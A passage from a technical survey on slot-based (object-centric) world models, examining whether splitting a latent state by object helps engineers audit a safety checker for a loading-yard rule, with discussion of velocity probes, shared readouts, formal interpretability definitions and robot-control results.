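The reserved position numbers in STAITUS and iSEE would give a checker something to difference, though neither model reserves a part for velocity. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSH-WM*, build the difference into the model. (Zhekai Wang is the first author here, and Zizhao Wang is the first author of *Dyn-O*.)

MOSH-WM starts from a frozen video version of Slot Attention called SAVi. It assigns every pixel to the slot with the strongest mask, summarises where each slot's pixels are, and passes the summary through a small learned network to get a position-like state $Q_t$. A second variable stands for momentum:

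$$P_t = \frac{Q_t - Q_{t-1}}{\Delta t}.$$

The slot vectors, which hold appearance, don't enter this calculation. Another network also learns an energy function $H(Q,P)$. In classical mechanics, the derivatives of the energy determine how a system moves. For a weight of mass 1 on a spring, $H = P^2/2 + kQ^2/2$, so $Q$ changes at the rate $P$, and $P$ changes at the rate $-kQ$, which pulls the weight back. MOSH-WM mixes such derivatives with learned changes $D^Q$ and $D^P$:

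$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + (1-\alpha)D_t^Q + \alpha\frac{\partial H}{\partial P}, \qquad P_{t+1} = P_t + (1-\alpha)D_t^P - \alpha\frac{\partial H}{\partial Q}.$$

The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and limit the size of the derivatives. Appearance can still affect the dynamics, because the network that predicts $D^Q$ and $D^P$ also receives the slots' visual history. This could help if heavy objects look different from light ones, but it also means repainting a vehicle could change its predicted path.

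$P$ tracks how fast the learned quantity $Q$ changes, which isn't the same as velocity in metres per second. Suppose the network learns $Q = x^2$ for an object at position $x$. An object moving at 1 m/s then has $P$ close to 2 at $x = 1$ and close to 10 at $x = 5$. A change in the visible outline also changes $Q$, so a parked van can appear to have momentum when someone walks in front of it. Once prediction begins, the model updates $Q$ and $P$ separately, so $P$ can drift away from the actual change in $Q$, though a checker could monitor that gap.

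In the main test, the model took six frames from OBJ3D, a set of simple simulated scenes, and predicted 30 more. Its LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, was 0.086, compared with 0.114 for SlotFormer, the best competing slot model on this measure. Its velocity error was 0.00127, against 0.00136 for the best competitor. Wang and colleagues computed this error by running both predicted and real frames through SAVi and comparing how the centres of the slots moved. The error therefore measures whether the predicted videos show the right motion, as estimated by SAVi, and doesn't compare $P$ with the simulator's true velocities. The results come from single training runs, so the 7% difference in velocity error may not be reliable.

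### Fixed slots in Slot-JEPA

*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes a set of slots from a few reference frames and keeps it fixed throughout a planning task, rather than letting the slots accumulate history. Only the masks change, and the model predicts the next masks from the current ones, the action and stored examples of earlier changes.

A fixed slot can't contain an object's current position or velocity. The centre of the object's mask gives its position, and velocity has to come from the difference between masks from different frames or from another input. Position can't leak back into the appearance code, because that code doesn't change when the object moves.

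But the model's memory doesn't necessarily contain the latest motion. The model picks stored examples with some randomness, favouring those with similar mask areas, centres and other state measurements. In two of the planar tests, where an agent moves between rooms or a ball rolls through a maze, the inputs include measured position and velocity. Slot-JEPA succeeded in all 50 attempts at each, but this doesn't show that it can infer velocity from video. In the robot-arm tests, where the listed inputs don't include velocity, it succeeded in 93 of 108 tasks, compared with 38 for a patch-based model with a similar encoder. Those figures measure planning, and a planner that gets a new observation after every few actions can correct many errors in velocity.

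### Direct measurements of velocity

Few researchers have tested directly for velocity in slots. Sood and Lee (2026) report the clearest result in *FORCE*. They simulated four objects, some connected by springs, trained slots on DINOv2 features, and tried several ways of estimating each object's velocity at the start of a prediction. The table gives the error as a percentage of the true velocity.

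| Source of the estimate | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Difference between smoothed positions | 64.8 |
| Movement of pixels under the slot's attention map | 66.7 |
| Positions over 16 frames | 81.1 |
| Slot vectors | 99.0 |
| Always guessing zero | 100 |

The slot vectors were almost useless for this purpose, even though their training included predicting the next frames. The reason may be that the prediction network had access to each slot's history and could compute velocity from it, so the current slot didn't have to contain velocity. Dreamweaver's decoder receives only the final slots, so they have to contain the information about motion. A prediction loss therefore puts velocity in the slot only if the predictor has no other way to get it. The 99% comes from a single trained encoder, though, and other slot models may do better.

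Even the best estimate was off by about two thirds. The centres of the attention maps were wrong by an average of 3.8 pixels in images 224 pixels wide. When Sood and Lee trained the same dynamics on true positions with added noise, predictions became worse than assuming straight-line motion once the noise passed about 1.7 pixels. If the image covered 20 m of the yard, 3.8 pixels would be 34 cm and 1.7 pixels would be 15 cm, although the 1.7-pixel threshold depends on how the simulated objects move.

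Giving the model true starting velocities improved its predictions of the effect of removing a spring. The score compares the direction of the predicted change with that of the true change, and 1 is perfect. When the model already had the correct list of connected pairs, true starting velocities raised the score from 0.25 to 0.38. Adding true positions didn't raise it further.

Video models without slots have been studied more, though *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) still reports only a few studies of physical knowledge in pretrained ones. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) used linear probes to predict the velocity of individual objects in CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding solids, and its charts show $R^2$ values of only about 0.2 or less. It also probes speed and direction separately, predicting the sine and cosine of the direction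 angle to avoid the jump where the angle wraps around.

### Mass, friction and other hidden properties

Friction and mass affect how velocity changes, so measuring them means differencing positions twice. With position errors of 2 cm at 10 frames a second, the acceleration computed from three frames can be wrong by 8 m/s². A box sliding with a friction coefficient of 0.3 slows down at about 2.9 m/s². *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (2025) reduces this error by converting the track to a view from above and fitting a parabola $x = \alpha t^2 + \beta t + c$ to all of it. The friction coefficient is then $2|\alpha|/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

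Some videos don't contain enough information to determine an object's friction. *CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) simulates objects being pushed. A force $F$ moves an object of mass $m$ only if $F/m$ exceeds $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, so if an object stays still, we can infer only a lower limit on its friction. Friction had almost no effect on how far balls travelled, because they roll, so no model could reliably infer a ball's friction from that distance.

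Mass is similarly hard to infer, because doubling both the force and the mass leaves the motion unchanged. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) therefore uses appearance as a stand-in for mass. This works when heavy things look heavy, but a loaded trolley can look the same as an empty one. If the brakes supply 2,000 N, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s stops in 1 m if it weighs 1,000 kg and in 2 m if it weighs 2,000 kg. The yard rule doesn't include mass, but predicting whether the vehicle will stop in time requires it.

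The probes for mass and friction were run on models without slots. Mehta and Baviskar's friction probe scored about 0.35 on frozen DINOv2 features. Tan and colleagues gave visually identical objects different masses, amounts of drag and stiffness. While a finger was touching the object, linear probes reached an $R^2$ of at most 0.29 for mass and 0.14 for drag in the models trained without labels for these properties. Probes couldn't recover stiffness until the model had to predict the force on the finger, which raised the $R^2$ to as much as 0.50. Giving the model the force only as an input didn't have this effect. A camera in a yard doesn't measure force, so it couldn't provide this training signal.

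Some hidden properties belong to a pair of objects, such as a tow rope between two vehicles, and don't fit naturally in a single slot. Sood and Lee's model infers a separate vector for each pair from 16 frames and then keeps it fixed. Connected pairs can be identified from these vectors with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. But a simple statistic based on the average distance between two objects reached 0.85, so the vectors may partly reflect distance.

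A probe can also read a hidden property accurately from a model that uses the property incorrectly. In one of Tan and colleagues' models, a probe read drag almost perfectly from objects gliding freely, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would travel further. In another model, drag was much harder to read, but the predicted distances shrank with drag at almost exactly the right rate.

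## Whether splitting by object makes the audit easier

Slots may make an audit much shorter, because one probe can serve every object.

### Five readouts instead of thirty

A readout is a probe that the checker relies on in daily operation. Suppose the loading yard contains six objects and the specification uses five attributes of each. With one undivided latent state, engineers need 30 readouts, one for each attribute of each object. Slot symmetry reduces this to five, because a readout for an attribute such as position works on every slot. In general, for $N$ objects with $K$ attributes each, slot symmetry reduces the number of readouts from $N \times K$ to $K$.

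Each shared readout also gets more test data. If engineers label 1,000 test frames with six objects each, each of the 30 separate readouts has 1,000 test cases, while each of the five shared ones has 6,000. A readout that makes no mistakes in $n$ independent tests has an error rate below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence, so the limit is 0.3% for a separate readout and 0.05% for a shared one. The real gain is smaller because objects in the same frame share the same light and camera, so their errors aren't independent.

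Adding a seventh object requires five new readouts in an undivided model but none in a slot model. The undivided model's separate readouts also need a fixed rule for which object counts as "object 4". Mansouri and colleagues showed that when objects look alike, any fixed order makes the code change abruptly as the objects move. Separate readouts may therefore not work at all for two identical vans.

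Splitting by object also simplifies the rule, because a checker can apply the same formula to all 30 ordered pairs of the six objects. To catch one dangerous pair, it needs five correct readings: both classes, both positions and the vehicle's velocity. It needs no more than five when there are more objects in the yard. After an alarm, an engineer can look up which two slots caused it and inspect their masks.

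Splitting by object also leaves less to inspect. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) controls simulated robot arms using four slots of 128 numbers each, or 512 in all. DINO-WM, a world model, uses 75,264 numbers, 384 for each of 196 image patches. Spieler and colleagues expect separate object codes to allow more direct and controllable reasoning about a scene.

### What the shared readouts leave to do

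An auditor still has to establish what the five readouts mean and check that they work across different kinds of object. An encoder may arrange attributes differently for people and vehicles, so a position readout fitted to vans needs a separate test on people.

Some slot models also weaken the symmetry between slots on purpose. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder whose slots start from fixed, learned vectors instead of random draws from one distribution. This can help an object stay in the same slot, but it also lets the model reserve slot 1 for the robot arm and encode the arm differently from other objects. An auditor can test for this by fitting a readout on all slots but one and applying it to the remaining slot.

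The audit also still requires some slot matching. The yard rule covers every pair, so the checker doesn't need to know which van is which within a single frame, but it must follow each van from frame to frame to compute velocity. Engineers also need to match slots to compare a predicted state with what happened later. Spieler and colleagues pair predicted slots with goal slots by choosing the smallest total distance, and they repeat this during planning. If an auditor measured prediction errors that way, the pairing could swap two similar vans and make the errors look smaller than they were.

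The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of readings. If six readings are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all six are right in only about 74% of frames. For all 30 readings, the figure is 21%. To get all 30 right in 95% of frames, each reading has to be right about 99.8% of the time. The arithmetic is the same for an undivided model, so slots neither cause nor remove this problem.

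Because the slots share a readout, their errors are unlikely to be independent. If dusk shifts the position readout, it may misplace all six objects at once. However the errors are related, six readings that are each right 95% of the time are all right in between 70% and 95% of frames. When errors occur together, more frames are entirely correct, but the remaining frames contain more errors. Shared errors are sometimes harmless. If the readout moves a person and a van by the same amount in the same direction, the distance between them stays right.

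False alarms grow faster than the number of objects, because every pair can cause one. If each of the 30 ordered pairs had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 26% of frames would contain at least one.

A relation that can't be computed from separate readings of two slots, such as one object being tied to another by a tow rope, needs a readout that takes both slots as input. The training examples for that readout have to cover the relevant combinations of classes.

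A missed object removes every pair that contains it. Spies and colleagues tested slots in networks that answer questions about relations between shapes. In one test, the answer depended on all six objects in the image. A network was 85% accurate with perfect slots, built from the true attributes, and 59% accurate with slots from Slot Attention. A closely related network that read ordinary image features without slots was 74% accurate. Spies and colleagues think a likely reason for the low accuracy with Slot Attention is that it often failed to capture every object. But on another dataset, a different network answered relational questions with 90% accuracy using Slot Attention and 80% using ordinary features.

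### Which score answers which question

The DCI scores measure different things, and each suits a different task in an audit.

| What the auditor wants to do | What the slot needs |
|---|---|
| Read the van's position | Informativeness for position |
| Move the van in the model and change nothing else | Disentanglement |
| Show that the planner ignores jacket colour | Completeness for colour, and no leakage |

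Applying the yard rule only requires reading values. A slot with low disentanglement can be adequate for that, as long as the probe is accurate for each attribute in the rule.

Changing a value is harder. Suppose an engineer wants to know what the model predicts if the van stands one metre closer to the gate. If the position block also holds size, editing it may make the van grow as well as move. High disentanglement rules this out, but the engineer still has to find and change any copy of the position in another block.

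Showing that a component ignores an attribute is harder still. Suppose the planner must not base its braking on the colour of a person's jacket. If one block holds all the information about colour, engineers can withhold that block from the planner. Completeness is meant to measure whether such a block exists, but it is computed from the blocks a probe uses. If two blocks each hold a full copy of the colour and the probe uses only one, completeness is 1 and the second copy goes undetected.

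The auditor therefore has to remove the colour block and train a new probe on what remains. The auditor should also test the other slots, since Brady and colleagues noticed that some slots stored information about other objects. If the new probe fails, the colour may still be there in a form that this kind of probe can't read. If it succeeds, it may only be using the object's class to predict the colour. This could happen if every person in the labelled scenes wore orange, so those scenes need people in many colours.

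### What guaranteed safety asks of a latent state

A LessWrong commenter discussing the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues writes that the world model only has to be good at predicting the variables that matter for the specification, and doesn't have to predict as well as the AI system it helps to check. For the yard, these variables are class, position and velocity, so the model could leave out colour. It might still need variables that aren't in the rule, such as a van's mass.

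Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, give a formal and stricter requirement. They want a map $v$ from the latent state $z$ to the smallest set of physical variables that fully describes how the environment changes. Write $\text{dyn}$ for the model's prediction of the next latent state and $\text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}$ for the true physical change. The map must satisfy

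$$v(\text{dyn}(z)) = \text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}(v(z)) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

Predicting first and then reading off the physical state must give the same result as reading it off first and then applying the true physics. A readout that always reports a yard empty except for parked vans would satisfy this equation, because parked vans stay parked, so the definition also requires $v(z)$ to be the true physical state.

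If a slot model meets this definition, $v$ can consist of the same few readouts applied to every slot. That makes $v$ easier to write down and test. The equation doesn't split up by slot, because a van's next position can depend on what it hits, so an auditor has to check the equation for all the slots together.

Peper and colleagues say distributed codes are the main reason world models lack physical meaning. They add that we can't get physical guarantees from reachability analysis, which computes every state a system could reach from a given set of starting states. Their own definition is more permissive because it allows $v$ to be any function. Even the first section's code with $r$ and $\theta$ could meet it, though a distributed code usually makes $v$ harder to find and its errors harder to bound.

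### An average and a bound

The condition in this definition must hold for all $z$, whereas the probe results in the literature on slots are accuracies averaged over test examples. Suppose a person is within 2 m of a moving vehicle in 1% of frames, and the position readout is wrong in half of those frames but right in all the others. Its accuracy is 99.5%, even though it is wrong in half of the frames where the rule matters.

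A bound over all states can support a prediction several steps ahead. Suppose the two sides of the equation differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every $z$, and the true physics increases the distance between two nearby states by at most a factor $L$ per step. If the first reading is exact, the error after $T$ steps is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}).$$

With $\epsilon = 5$ cm, $L = 1.1$ and ten steps, this limit is about 80 cm. An average error of 5 cm gives no such limit, because one bad state along the way can produce an error of any size.

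In principle, it is possible to prove a bound for small readouts and prediction networks if someone specifies the region of latent states to cover. The encoder is harder because nobody has a mathematical description of every image a yard camera might produce. A proof about latent states therefore doesn't show whether the encoder maps an unfamiliar scene to the right state. A University of York post on safety assurance makes the related objection that engineers have to consider what could happen when sensors degrade or assumptions fail, while world models learn what usually happens and typically don't represent safety-relevant concepts explicitly.

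Peper and colleagues suggest training methods to bring the latent state closer to their definition. They would divide this state by function, for example into one branch for the vehicle and its surroundings, one for relations between agents, and one for everything else that matters. The relations branch could hold the tow rope that fits in neither slot. But the third branch is an ordinary unlabelled code, and it could contain a second copy of the van's position unless training prevents this.

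They also want physical parts of the code to respond correctly to changes in the image. Changing the brightness of a scene shouldn't change a reading of position, and moving an object should change it by the right amount. Labels can help where they exist, and so can weaker information, such as a range that must contain the true position. For noisy positions $p_t$, they suggest a penalty on $\lVert p_t - 2p_{t+1} + p_{t+2} \rVert^2$, which is zero when an object moves at constant velocity. The penalty reduces jitter, but it also penalises sharp braking by a van, so too strong a penalty could smooth away a dangerous event.

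*Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) follows this approach without requiring exact labels. It ties some latent dimensions to physical variables and uses a partly known model of the dynamics to control how they change. A safety monitor could then detect a predicted move into an occupied lane. The named variables come from supervision and physics, whereas slots get their structure from grouping parts of the image. The two are compatible, but a model with named physical variables doesn't need slots to be auditable, especially if the number of objects is fixed.

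### Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

An intervention test checks whether the dynamics model uses the information that a readout relies on. Engineers change the latent state and see how the prediction changes.

Suppose engineers have two recordings that are identical except that the van is one metre further forward in the second. They replace only the van's slot in the first recording with the one from the second, then run the dynamics model with the same actions. If the model uses the slot correctly, its predictions should match the future of the second recording. As a control, the engineers swap in a slot that differs only in the van's colour, which should not change the predicted path. If the van can interact with a nearby person, they also check that the prediction for the person changes as it should.

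The engineers then test a particular readout by repeating the swap with only the part of the slot that the readout uses. Suppose the position readout uses block A, but block B contains a second copy of the position. The dynamics model takes a weighted average of the two, with 20% of the weight on A. Changing the position in A by one metre shifts the van's predicted position by 20 cm. The same change in B shifts the prediction by 80 cm but leaves the current reading unchanged. A checker that reads only A would therefore miss most of what determines the prediction.

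Slots make this test easier, because the engineer can change an object by replacing its slot. In an undivided state, the engineer would first have to find a direction that moves the van without affecting anything else. The test has weaknesses with or without slots. A slot assembled from parts of two recordings may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model may respond oddly for that reason alone. Swapping whole slots from real recordings reduces this risk but can't show which part of the slot matters. The result also covers only the tested cases, so it doesn't provide a bound for all states.

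### Models that separate objects without slots

Slots would be less useful if models without them also learned to represent objects separately. *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects* (Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five datasets of moving objects. The three simpler ones contained blocks, flat shapes, and bodies attracting each other. The other two contained realistic simulations of colliding 3D objects.

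CWM and C-SWM are world models trained with the same kind of loss. CWM has one undivided vector for the scene, and C-SWM has a slot for each object. Both predicted ten steps ahead, or three on the realistic datasets. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the model's own code for the true final frame than to its codes for the other frames in a set of 1,000. CWM matched or beat C-SWM on all five datasets. In a separate comparison of image reconstruction, Slot Attention had a small advantage over models without slots, but the advantage shrank with more training data.

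The researchers then tested whether CWM's codes kept objects separate. They took pairs of frames in which only one object had changed, subtracted one code from the other and took the absolute values. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the changed object from these differences. With the most training data, its accuracy was close to 100% on the blocks and attracting bodies and about 70% on the other three sets. Guessing would give 25% for the four flat shapes and 20% for the five cubes in one of the realistic sets. A similar model that wasn't trained to predict the next state scored close to chance.

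The objects' codes still overlapped. A small version of an example from Saanum and colleagues shows what this means for an audit. Suppose objects A and B have positions $a$ and $b$, and the model stores

$$z_1 = 0.1a + 0.9b, \qquad z_2 = 0.9a + 0.1b.$$

An auditor can easily tell which object moved, because moving A mostly changes $z_2$ and moving B mostly changes $z_1$. A linear readout can also recover A's position exactly, as $a = 1.125\,z_2 - 0.125\,z_1$. But both coordinates depend on both objects, so withholding $z_1$ from a planner would not make it ignore B.

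These results weaken the argument that a model needs slots to predict well or to separate objects, but they are less informative about how easy the model is to audit. The classifier identifies which object changed, but not its position, colour or speed. Because the test removes the signs, a move to the left can look the same as an equal move to the right. The prediction score measures distances in each model's own code, so it doesn't give an error in metres.

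The classifier also relies on a fixed list of objects. In the yard, vans and people come and go, and a classifier trained to recognise changes in "the heart" or "the square" has no output for a new arrival. Even if a linear readout worked well for every attribute of every object, engineers would need 30 readouts for the example with six objects and five attributes.

Saanum and colleagues suggest that overlap may help a model generalise. In CWM, the same kind of change, such as a push in one direction, altered the code in similar ways for different objects, more so than in the slot model. The comparison seems to treat all the slots as one long vector, so the same push counts as different when it affects slot 2 instead of slot 5. The changes inside each slot could still be identical, which is what a shared readout requires. But if pushing the red cube and pushing the blue cube changed an undivided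 code in exactly the same way, no classifier could identify which cube had moved.

### Slot models in control

Newer studies use slot models to control simulated robots. They measure task success, but also show what happens to slots when objects touch or look unfamiliar.

Spieler and colleagues give their controller a picture of the goal. The controller predicts how the slots will change under a planned sequence of actions and adjusts the actions until the predicted slots are close to the goal's slots. A policy learned from expert demonstrations supplies the first plan. The table shows success rates in per cent over 50 attempts.

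| Controller | Press button | Pull lever | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64 | 52 | 42 | 22 |
| The same without slots | 62 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
| Slot-MPC without the learned first plan | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 64 | 56 | 30 | 0 |
| DINO-WM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the best evidence for slots. Removing them had little effect on success in the two easier tasks but more than halved it in the harder ones. DINO-WM's zero scores are weaker evidence, because Slot-MPC also failed every attempt at the harder tasks when it planned without the learned first plan.

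Spieler and colleagues also tried comparing the slots' masks with the goal's masks instead of comparing the slot vectors. An auditor could easily inspect the masks, but success on the two harder tasks fell to 30% and 10%. The controller therefore worked better with the slot vectors, even though nobody had identified what they encoded.

To test whether better slots lead to better plans, Nazirjonov and colleagues took an encoder at several stages of its training and built a world model on each version. On a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, planning success rose with mask quality (correlation 0.96) and levelled off once the masks were good. The encoder's other abilities may also have improved during training, so better masks may not explain all of the gain.

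They also found that poor slots can support good control. An earlier encoder, VideoSAUR, split objects into fragments and mixed them with the background. The model built on it still succeeded 85.3% of the time when given extra input about the robot's own position and a modified training task. The model with clean slots reached 84.7% without either. An auditor could not tell from these success rates alone that one model had no slot for a whole object.

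Mask scores can mislead too. In a second task, a robot arm moved a small cube. The arm took up most of the scored area, so the cube had little effect on the score, even though the task depended on it. A person standing beside a large van could have just as little effect. In the example pictures, the arm also shared a slot with its shadow. If a van shared a slot with its shadow, a position computed from the mask would shift towards the shadow and drift over the day as the sun moved.

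The researchers then changed the scenes' appearance without retraining the models. When the objects in the block-pushing task changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate. The success rate of DINO-WM, which also uses pretrained image features, fell moderately, while that of LeWM, which learned a single vector from scratch, collapsed. Nazirjonov and colleagues think the pretrained features explain much of the robustness. All the models failed when the objects changed shape, because shape affects how objects move on contact. A new type of vehicle in a yard could cause the same problem, with or without slots.

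In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) tested a model that reserves separate numbers for each object's position, depth, scale, transparency and appearance. They expected this separation to help a robot learn. The model reconstructed images well, but the robot learned to reach for a cube and then struggled to grasp and lift it. Overall, the model did worse than DreamerV3.

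To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched an object. The object's position, scale and appearance codes began to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was only close. They suspect that these shifts disrupted the robot's policy, but they trained each version only twice and didn't test that explanation directly. Even if it is wrong, the pattern is troubling for a safety checker because the readings became less reliable as two objects approached each other. A rule about the distance between people and vehicles depends most on readings taken when they are close together.

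Slots may also fail to stay separate once the rest of the model uses them. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) introduces COMET, which searches through possible actions using predicted slots. Averaged over eight tasks, COMET did better early in training than the methods it was compared with. It did not do better on lifting a block, and the researchers point to slots that sometimes merged the block with the background.

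COMET gives every object a "causality score" between 0 and 1, which scales the action-choosing network's attention to that object. Vakhitov and colleagues say that focusing on relevant objects makes decisions easier to interpret, but they caution that the scores are learned weights for relevance and don't identify causal effects. Before the scores apply, a transformer lets all the slots exchange information, so the vector for a van may contain a person's position. The chosen action may therefore depend on the person even when the person's score is zero. To show that it doesn't, an auditor would have to change the person's slot before the transformer and check that the action stays the same.
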